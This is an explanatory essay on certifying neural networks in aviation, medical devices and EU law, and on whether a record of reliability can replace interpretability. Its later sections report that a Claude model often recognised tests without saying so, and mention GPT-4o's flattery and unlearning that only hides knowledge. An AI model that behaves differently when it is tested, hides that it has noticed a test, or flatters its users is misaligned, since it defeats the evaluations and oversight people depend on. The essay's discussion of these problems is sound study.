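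Full coverage does not prove that code is right. Suppose the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote `(A and B) or C`. This version gives the same answers as the correct code on all four tests, and the tests satisfy MC/DC for it too. But it would extend the spoilers during take-off, when the wheels spin fast and the spoilers are not armed. A tester who thought about take-off would catch the error, and so would a reviewer who compared the line with its requirement. Coverage is one check among several, and most of the others depend on people being able to read the code.

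### The same steps for a trained network

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a network that finds the runway in pictures from a camera on the aircraft's nose. The first step, the safety assessment, can assign a level in the usual way, because a wrong runway position is as dangerous from a network as from ordinary code.

Traceability fails when developers try to refine high-level requirements into low-level ones. "Report the runway's position to within five metres" is a reasonable high-level requirement, but nobody can turn it into instructions for each neuron. A developer could list every parameter as a low-level requirement, such as "parameter 48,210 equals 0.0317". Every parameter would then trace to a requirement, but a reviewer would still not know what any of them was for. The requirements would also change each time the network was retrained. DO-178C still works for the code that runs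 the network, but not for the parameters.

Full coverage is too easy to achieve with a neural network. Much of the code is a loop that applies the same few lines to every neuron, so one picture may be enough to run every statement and produce both results of the test for negative sums. Even if engineers wrote out a separate decision for each neuron, they would need few inputs. In a network with 300 neurons, the size of those for ACAS Xu, 15 random inputs have a 98% chance of turning every neuron both on and off at least once, if each neuron is independently on for half of all inputs. This would also satisfy MC/DC, because each decision has only one condition, but it would leave almost all of the 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations untested.

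In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed measuring the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that tests designed to raise this share exposed fewer faults and used pictures that looked less natural. Researchers have since proposed stricter measures that count combinations of neurons, but a higher count has no clear link with safety as long as nobody knows what the combinations represent.

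The coverage rule also no longer exposes unintended functions. The switch M was a separate item in the code, and it stood out because no test had used it. If a network has learned to treat a patch of grass as the edge of a road, the parameters behind that error also help produce its correct answers. Ordinary tests use all of them, so there are no unused parameters to investigate.

Part of the specification is now in the training data. If no training picture shows a wet runway at dusk, the network has no example of what to do there, even if a written requirement mentions all weather. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that developers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by refining requirements, and that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE,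 an American standards organisation, had reached a similar view in 2021. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* analyses why engineers cannot rely on the existing standards for AI.

### Learning assurance

EASA calls its replacement "learning assurance". Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the data and in training, and that the finished model meets its requirements on inputs it has not seen. The evidence comes from the process and from statistics, and developers do not have to explain each parameter.

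Developers first define the conditions in which the model may operate, known as the operational design domain. For the runway detector, these might include distance, light, weather and runway type. Developers have to show that their pictures represent these conditions, are correctly labelled and come from traceable sources. The pictures used for the final test must be independent of those used for training.

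For example, ten types of runway, six ranges of distance, five kinds of weather and four kinds of light make 1,200 combinations. At a hundred pictures of each, engineers need 120,000 pictures. If they realise that dirt on the lens matters too and divide it into five degrees, they need 600,000. In effect, they measure coverage of the outside world instead of coverage of the code. This method covers only the conditions that someone thinks to include. Engineers can list all the conditions in a program by reading it, but they have no text that lists everything that may affect a camera.

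Developers also need evidence of generalisation, meaning that good results on the test pictures will carry over to new ones. If a model is wrong on a share *e* of *n* independent test pictures, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate in the same conditions is at most

*e* + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

If a model misclassifies 1% of 10,000 test pictures, the upper limit on its true error rate is about 2.2% at 95% confidence. Reducing the margin between the measured rate and the limit from 1.2 percentage points to 0.1 takes about 1.5 million pictures. These figures assume that the pictures are independent, but 10,000 frames from 20 landings are closer to 20 independent tests than to 10,000. Other formulas calculate a limit from the training error and the model's flexibility, without a test set, but for large networks they often give limits above 100%, which are useless.

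Code coverage loses its value for neural networks, and certifying them means returning to statistical methods that software engineers had given up. In 2001 Hayhurst and colleagues wrote that the usual statistical approaches to quality, which work for physical devices, do not apply to software, and they gave this as one reason for relying on code coverage. But testing cannot confirm one-in-a-billion failure rates, so a network in the most critical roles would need a conventional system to check or replace it.

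After approval, engineers have to monitor the model for falling performance and for inputs outside its permitted conditions. Under EASA's proposals, a model may not keep learning in service, so developers have to retrain it on the ground and put each new version through a documented change process.

Explanation has a more modest role. EASA's most detailed guidance on machine learning, a concept paper, separates explanations for engineers and accident investigators from explanations for the system's users. Pilots mainly need to know how far they can trust an output and when to take over. EASA wants the level of explanation to suit the situation, and it lists the limits of human comprehension among the difficulties its guidance must deal with. The guidance therefore does not, in principle, exclude a network that nobody can interpret.

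### Objections from pilots and engineers

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants to exclude black-box systems from safety-critical uses. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on EASA's proposed rules, it argues that such systems are unsuitable for these uses and that the label "AI" does not justify less control or understanding. EASA replies in the same article that it will at first limit how critical a function AI may perform, and that its rules address unintended behaviour and inputs outside the permitted conditions. These measures reduce the harm that a misunderstood network could cause, but they do not meet the association's demand, because they do not let anyone follow how the network reaches its outputs.

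*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out that the operational design domain is central to learning assurance but that developers get no further guidance on how to define one, and it proposes a method. EASA has funded research on some of the gaps, including how to judge whether data are complete and whether a model will generalise. EASA's concept paper describes its objectives as usable but not definitive guidance.

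The rules are still unfinished. EASA published the second issue of the concept paper in March 2024 and proposed a third in June 2026, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may be absent or far away (EASA, 2026). The first formal rule proposal, from November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments on it closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet published its responses in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

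The matching industry standard, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, is late. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE later moved the target to the third quarter of 2026, after industry commented extensively on a draft.

The rules are still a proposal, so no system can have full approval under them, but EASA can use the concept paper in individual certification projects in the meantime. The paper's examples, such as a visual landing system from the Swiss company Daedalean and automatic taxiing from Boeing, are demonstrations, not approvals. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve systems that share decisions with people before 2035, or systems whose decisions people cannot override before 2050. Simple assistants should come much earlier.

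### Medical devices and evidence from patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also asks developers for software requirements and test records, but it judges a trained model mainly by its performance. By July 2025, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

Almost all of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. None of the three routes requires the maker to explain the model's parameters.

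IDx-DR, which looks for eye disease in people with diabetes, shows what the FDA accepts instead. In 2018 it became the first device the agency allowed to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image. Researchers tested it at ten primary care sites and could analyse the results of 819 patients. IDx-DR identified 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others (90%). The researchers had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

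This evidence measures the device's results directly, whereas the evidence for aircraft software requires inferring good results from good documents. But 198 patients are a small sample, and the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 92%. The trial also covered only one type of camera and certain kinds of patient. A doctor can accept a device that misses one case in eight if many patients would otherwise have no eye examination, but that argument can't justify a flight control that fails one time in eight.

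Updating a trained model in a medical device used to be a problem, because each significant change could require a new submission to the FDA. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The agency published its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. A plan has to describe the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

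Suppose a device finds collapsed lungs in X-rays from three makes of scanner, and the company wants to add a fourth. Under its plan, the company might have to collect 2,000 labelled images from the new scanner, retrain the model and test it on images that the developers have never used. The new version might need to detect at least 90% of cases on the new scanner, with its detection rate on the old ones falling by no more than one percentage point. If it passes, the company can release it without asking the regulator again; otherwise the old version stays in use. The plan cannot cover a change to a different disease.

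The plan is a sensible way to handle the side effects of retraining because it sets the test for them before anyone knows the result. But a model could meet both conditions and still get worse for a group of patients too small to affect the average.

Researchers have criticised the quality of the evidence the FDA accepts more than the lack of readable models. Eric Wu and colleagues found that, of 130 AI devices the agency had cleared by 2020, 126 had only retrospective tests, which use old records instead of following new patients. The public documents for 93 of the 130 reported no test at more than one site. The team also trained a model to detect collapsed lungs at each of three hospitals, and each model did worse at the other two. In 2025 Tinglong Dai and colleagues reported that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

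The FDA has begun to address some of these concerns. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that companies report results for different groups of patients and plan how to monitor devices in use. In September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in practice, which suggests it had not yet settled on a method.

Under American law, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption. A program that applies a published formula to a patient's age and blood pressure may qualify, while a network that outputs only a risk score probably needs the FDA's permission. The exemption thus substitutes the doctor's ability to check the reasons for the regulator's own review, but the law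 does not require every device to provide such reasons.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to many industries. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. Some of these are systems used for purposes on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and deciding who gets a loan. Others are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an independent assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do.

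| Article | Duty | Evidence that could satisfy it without a readable model |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Organisations that use the system must be able to interpret its output and use it properly | Instructions that give error rates, known weaknesses and the meaning of each score |
| 14, human oversight | People must be able to monitor the system, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it | Training, warnings and a stop control |
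| 15, accuracy | The system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout its life | Test results, backup systems and defences against adversarial examples |
| 86, explanation | People whom certain decisions seriously affect can ask for the system's role and the main elements of the decision | An account of the factors that mattered and of what the staff decided |

None of these articles requires a model's parameters to be understandable. Article 13 comes closest by requiring a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for its users, but it links this transparency to interpreting the output. It requires information that helps to explain an output only "where applicable". A court could still interpret these words more strictly. Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, which leaves much to technical standards that European committees have been slow to finish.

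Article 14 relies heavily on human oversight. In 2022 the legal and policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide it. A loan officer who sees a score of 0.794 and no reason for it has little basis for overruling it. EASA tells other authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and the Act warns of people's tendency to trust automatic outputs too much. Even a loan officer who knows about this tendency needs a reason to disagree with the score, which a good explanation might provide.

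Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles a rejected loan applicant to a clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements of the decision from the bank, not from the company that built the model. The right covers most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, but not medical devices as such, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

A ruling on an older law suggests what "meaningful" may require. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used in the check, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that describing how different personal data would have changed the result might help.

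By this standard, a bank that published all its model's parameters would still have explained nothing. It could do better by rerunning the model with a higher income or without the missed payment to see whether the decision changes, which doesn't require understanding how the model works internally. Feature attribution scores are a riskier basis for the letter to the applicant, since they may not show what would have changed the outcome. Even an accurate list of changes that would alter the decision shows only how the model behaves, not whether its reasons are good.

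Articles 13 to 15 of the Act apply to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 obliges the EU to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules, and EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to those requirements. Meeting the same transparency and oversight requirements may therefore take more evidence for aircraft software than for banking software.

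The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

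Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. It is therefore unclear whether a rejected applicant can use Article 86 before December 2027. Until then, the safer claim is the one the Austrian customer made under data protection law, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing.

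## Whether a record of reliability can replace understanding

The FDA accepted a trial of IDx-DR that measured how often the device detected eye disease but did not examine how it did so. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended such decisions by comparing trained models with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

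London adds that plausible theories have often harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never gain approval. London argues that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is a "lethal prejudice" where knowledge of causes is this poor. He would restrict each model to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses.

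Critics reply that a less accurate model may still be better for patients if doctors make better use of it. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time by themselves, a black box is right 95% of the time, and a readable model is right 92% of the time. Suppose also that doctors follow the black box in 60% of cases and the readable model in 90%. If they are no better than chance at choosing when to follow a model, they end up right 89% of the time with the black box and 91% with the readable one. Only a trial of doctors using each model could detect this, so the objection also supports London's demand for trials.

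### When a record justifies trust

A good record can be the result of luck, since someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin will get them all right about once in 1,000 attempts and still have a 50% chance on the next question. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) therefore base trust on the process that produced the results. Under their view, called computational reliabilism, a doctor may believe a program's advice on a chemotherapy dose if the program is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

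They take over four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- comparisons with known solutions and experimental data
- checks on whether a result depends on a questionable simplification in the model
- a history of successes and failures with similar systems
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot replace evidence of reliability. If a second program produces a heat map to explain the first, someone has to show that the second program is right, and it may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to saliency maps, some of which looked the same for random networks as for trained ones. It is weaker against explanations that researchers test by intervening in the model, and it does not apply to a readable model, which needs no second program. Durán and Jongsma also call transparency necessary at one point, which is hard to reconcile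 with their claim that reliabilism does not require it.

In their view, a program's reliability justifies believing its prediction but not yet acting on it. If a reliable program predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are trying to keep the baby safe. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

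In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan questioned whether there is a black box problem at all. Krishnan argues that words such as "interpretability" have no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as fairness or justification. A regulator who suspects that a loan model penalises foreign applicants can compare its decisions across groups without interpreting its parameters. Wetzel and colleagues answer the first point by listing several meanings of interpretation, such as explaining one prediction or explaining a model's general behaviour. The second point seems right for any aim that can be tested, but it is less helpful for faults that nobody has thought of.

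### Doctors are opaque too

Søgaard asks what people are comparing networks with. One of his examples is a doctor called Mary, whose sleep apnoea patients have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She now diagnoses sleep apnoea in Eric, who also has them. Mary may not know whether the eyebrows influenced her, and nobody can replay her career to find out. By contrast, people can in principle inspect every step of a network's calculation, as well as its training history if someone recorded it.

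An engineer could also rerun a network on Eric's photograph after editing it to thin his eyebrows, whereas Mary cannot diagnose him again as if she had never seen him. So it would be inconsistent to accept Mary's judgement but reject a network merely because nobody can fully explain it.

People trust doctors on more than their record. They know roughly how humans make mistakes, and they can question a doctor or take away a licence. Doctors also differ from one another, so a second doctor may correct the first one's mistake. If 1,000 hospitals use the same network, they all share its mistake, and a second copy will repeat it.

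### Checks around a black hole image

The Event Horizon Telescope links radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. Its data are so sparse that many different images fit them, and software has to fill the gaps. The analysis takes years. The team published its first image, from 2017 observations, in 2019, and an image from 2018 data in 2024. Machine learning could speed this up, but an opaque program might add features that aren't really there.

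Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that astronomers can trust such a program without understanding its inner workings if they meet four conditions. The first three are enough for repeat observations of familiar objects, but anything new also requires the fourth.

| Condition | Example from astronomy |
|---|---|
| The training data cover a wide range of plausible cases | For the first image, the team prepared some of its conventional software with discs and pairs of blobs as well as rings |
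| Researchers keep track of biases from their own choices | Researchers trained one program on random noise patterns to see whether it could still reconstruct black holes |
| They test the program where they already have good results | New pictures of the same black hole at the same resolution |
| Independent methods agree | Different programs found a ring but put its bright spots in different places, so the team trusted only the ring |

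A search for asteroids in old Hubble images shows how such checks work. More than 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, which researchers used to train a network. The network then reported 2,487 new trails, but experts confirmed only 1,701, or 68%, so it was not very reliable alone. The experts' checks justified the final list but could not reveal trails the network had missed.

PRIMO, a machine learning program, has used the data behind an earlier picture of a black hole to produce one about twice as sharp. It learned from more than 30,000 simulated pictures which fine details tend to accompany which coarse ones. Doboszewski and Elder do not trust the extra detail, because no independent method can confirm it. The simulations are also doubtful for the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, where no single simulation has matched all 11 observational constraints. These doubts remain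 even though PRIMO does not use a deep network and its method is fairly easy to understand, so understanding the program is not enough to settle whether its picture is right.

The case is good evidence that outside checks can justify the use of an opaque method. It is less clear how far this applies outside science, because astronomers can wait until a second method gives the same result, and a wrong picture harms almost nobody. Doboszewski and Elder accept that there are good reasons to prefer readable models in criminal justice, where a defendant may deserve assurance that race played no part in a decision.

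### What a record leaves out

Rudin objects to black boxes mainly where mistakes can ruin lives, as in court or hospital. A low average error rate does little to help a prisoner whose own score is wrong, and that prisoner cannot challenge a calculation that nobody can follow. Creel is concerned with the errors that opacity hides from scientists. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider could keep a random sample of the collisions their software discards and check it later, but the sample would probably miss a new and very rare kind of event.

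A record of reliability also includes successes achieved for the wrong reasons. Wetzel and colleagues want physicists to interpret their models partly to check that the models use meaningful patterns rather than quirks of the data. The network that recognised sunshine instead of tanks would have failed on one photograph of a friendly tank under cloud, but somebody had to think of that test, and an explanation of the network would have suggested it.

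A company can withdraw a model after a failure without knowing what went wrong, as it can withdraw a drug. But it needs at least a rough idea of the cause to predict whether the replacement will fail in the same way.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the broadest case for looking inside models. He argues that people cannot set firm limits on the errors of systems they don't understand, which keeps AI out of some uses where a few mistakes would be very harmful. Developers can find tricks that defeat a model's safeguards only by trial and error. If they could see what knowledge a model contains, they might be able to block all such tricks systematically.

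He hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up that would probably find most kinds of fault, including a tendency to deceive. He bet strongly that such a scan would exist within five to ten years, but feared that very powerful systems would arrive first. He considers it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

Anthropic sells AI and hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, so Amodei is not a neutral judge of its prospects. He also reported a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, which now looks too optimistic because Anthropic's researchers still advise scepticism about individual claims in their most readable descriptions of a model's activations. His reasons for wanting such a tool do not depend on meeting that date.

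### New inputs, new versions and recognised tests

The comparison with medicines assumes that future cases will resemble those in the trial. This is doubtful even for medicines because, as London acknowledges, patients in a clinic often differ from those in a trial. Models can be much more sensitive to such differences. Doboszewski and Elder describe a neural network that estimated the density of matter in a simulated universe to within 10% from a single galaxy. It failed on galaxies from a different simulation, and it was hard to tell why because the network was opaque.

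When engineers can foresee how inputs will change, better measurement is the best remedy. Testing the model on the second set of galaxies was enough to reveal the failure, and a hospital can likewise test a model on its own patients before using it. Understanding the model helps with changes nobody has foreseen.

London says the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk of death was correct about patients who received the usual intensive care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to send home. That is right, but the researchers noticed the mismatch because they could read a rule about asthma. A trial of sending patients home might have revealed it only after some of them had died.

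Frequent new versions also limit how much evidence a model's record can provide. Aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago, so evidence about it accumulates, but a new version of a model starts again from zero, just as a new molecule needs new trials. If a company replaces its model every four months and checks 50,000 results a month, no version's record exceeds 200,000 cases. Even without a single failure, such a record can show only that the failure rate is probably below about one in 67,000.

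Understanding could in principle save some of that work, if engineers knew that the part of the model behind a behaviour had not changed. It can rarely do so at present, even for networks as small as those for modular addition, so companies do better to automate their tests, release each new version to a few users first and keep the old one ready.

Test results are weakest as evidence of reliability when a system can tell a test from real use, because it may behave differently in the two. A pill does the same thing in a trial as at home, but patients may behave differently when they know which treatment they are getting, so researchers conceal it from them. Developers can similarly make tests look like ordinary requests, and they can monitor real use. But they cannot be sure they have removed every clue that a request is a test. Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised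 tests without mentioning it.

Amodei compares judging a model's honesty by its behaviour with asking people whether they are terrorists. An investigator may learn something from the answers, but they are clearly unreliable. Evidence from inside the model would help most here, because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

A detector that responds when a model recognises that it is being tested would be useful if it worked, even if no one understood the rest of the model. Engineers would have to establish how often the detector is right, and if it is itself a language model, they would be relying on the record of another black box. Durán and Jongsma's reliabilism would then apply to the detector instead of the model. This is still progress if researchers can test the detector on models with known faults.

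### Is complete explanation the wrong goal?

A month after Amodei's essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which argues against tracing a model's behaviour to particular neurons and circuits. They note that meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule, and psychologists explain decisions without following every neuron. In their view, a large model is also a complex system, with countless weak connections, and researchers should study it at a higher level.

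They also argue that a short explanation of a leading model must leave out rare cases, where many dangers lie. The model's parameters fill terabytes, while a paragraph a person can grasp holds about a kilobyte, roughly a billionth as much. If a paragraph could describe everything the model does, developers would not need such a large model.

This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but it doesn't rule out a short explanation of one fault. Pomerleau's steering network had thousands of weights, yet one sentence about its reliance on grass was enough to suggest a repair.

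Hendrycks and Hiscott say that years of work on understanding the insides of models have produced almost no useful results. In one study they cite, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers used different text. In another, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

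They instead prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Engineers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and change them to alter the model's behaviour. This also involves looking inside the model, so the disagreement is partly about how much detail engineers need. They list making models unlearn dangerous knowledge as one use. More detailed checks are valuable there, because unlearning often hides the knowledge without removing it.

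Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers several objections of this kind. Potts argues that networks should be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up on, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is encouraging but not decisive, since Jonas and Kording's methods failed to recover a microprocessor's design even with complete access to it. Potts also disputes the claim that interpretability research has brought no benefits. In 2013, for example, two researchers developed a way to see what an image classifier responds to and used it to find a better classifier.

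Potts largely agrees with the critics on safety. He thinks most gains so far have come from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing the surrounding software well. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery from its answers, and as far as the public knows, fixing it did not require finding a circuit. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely for now on large teams of people and AI systems that try to expose its weaknesses. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.
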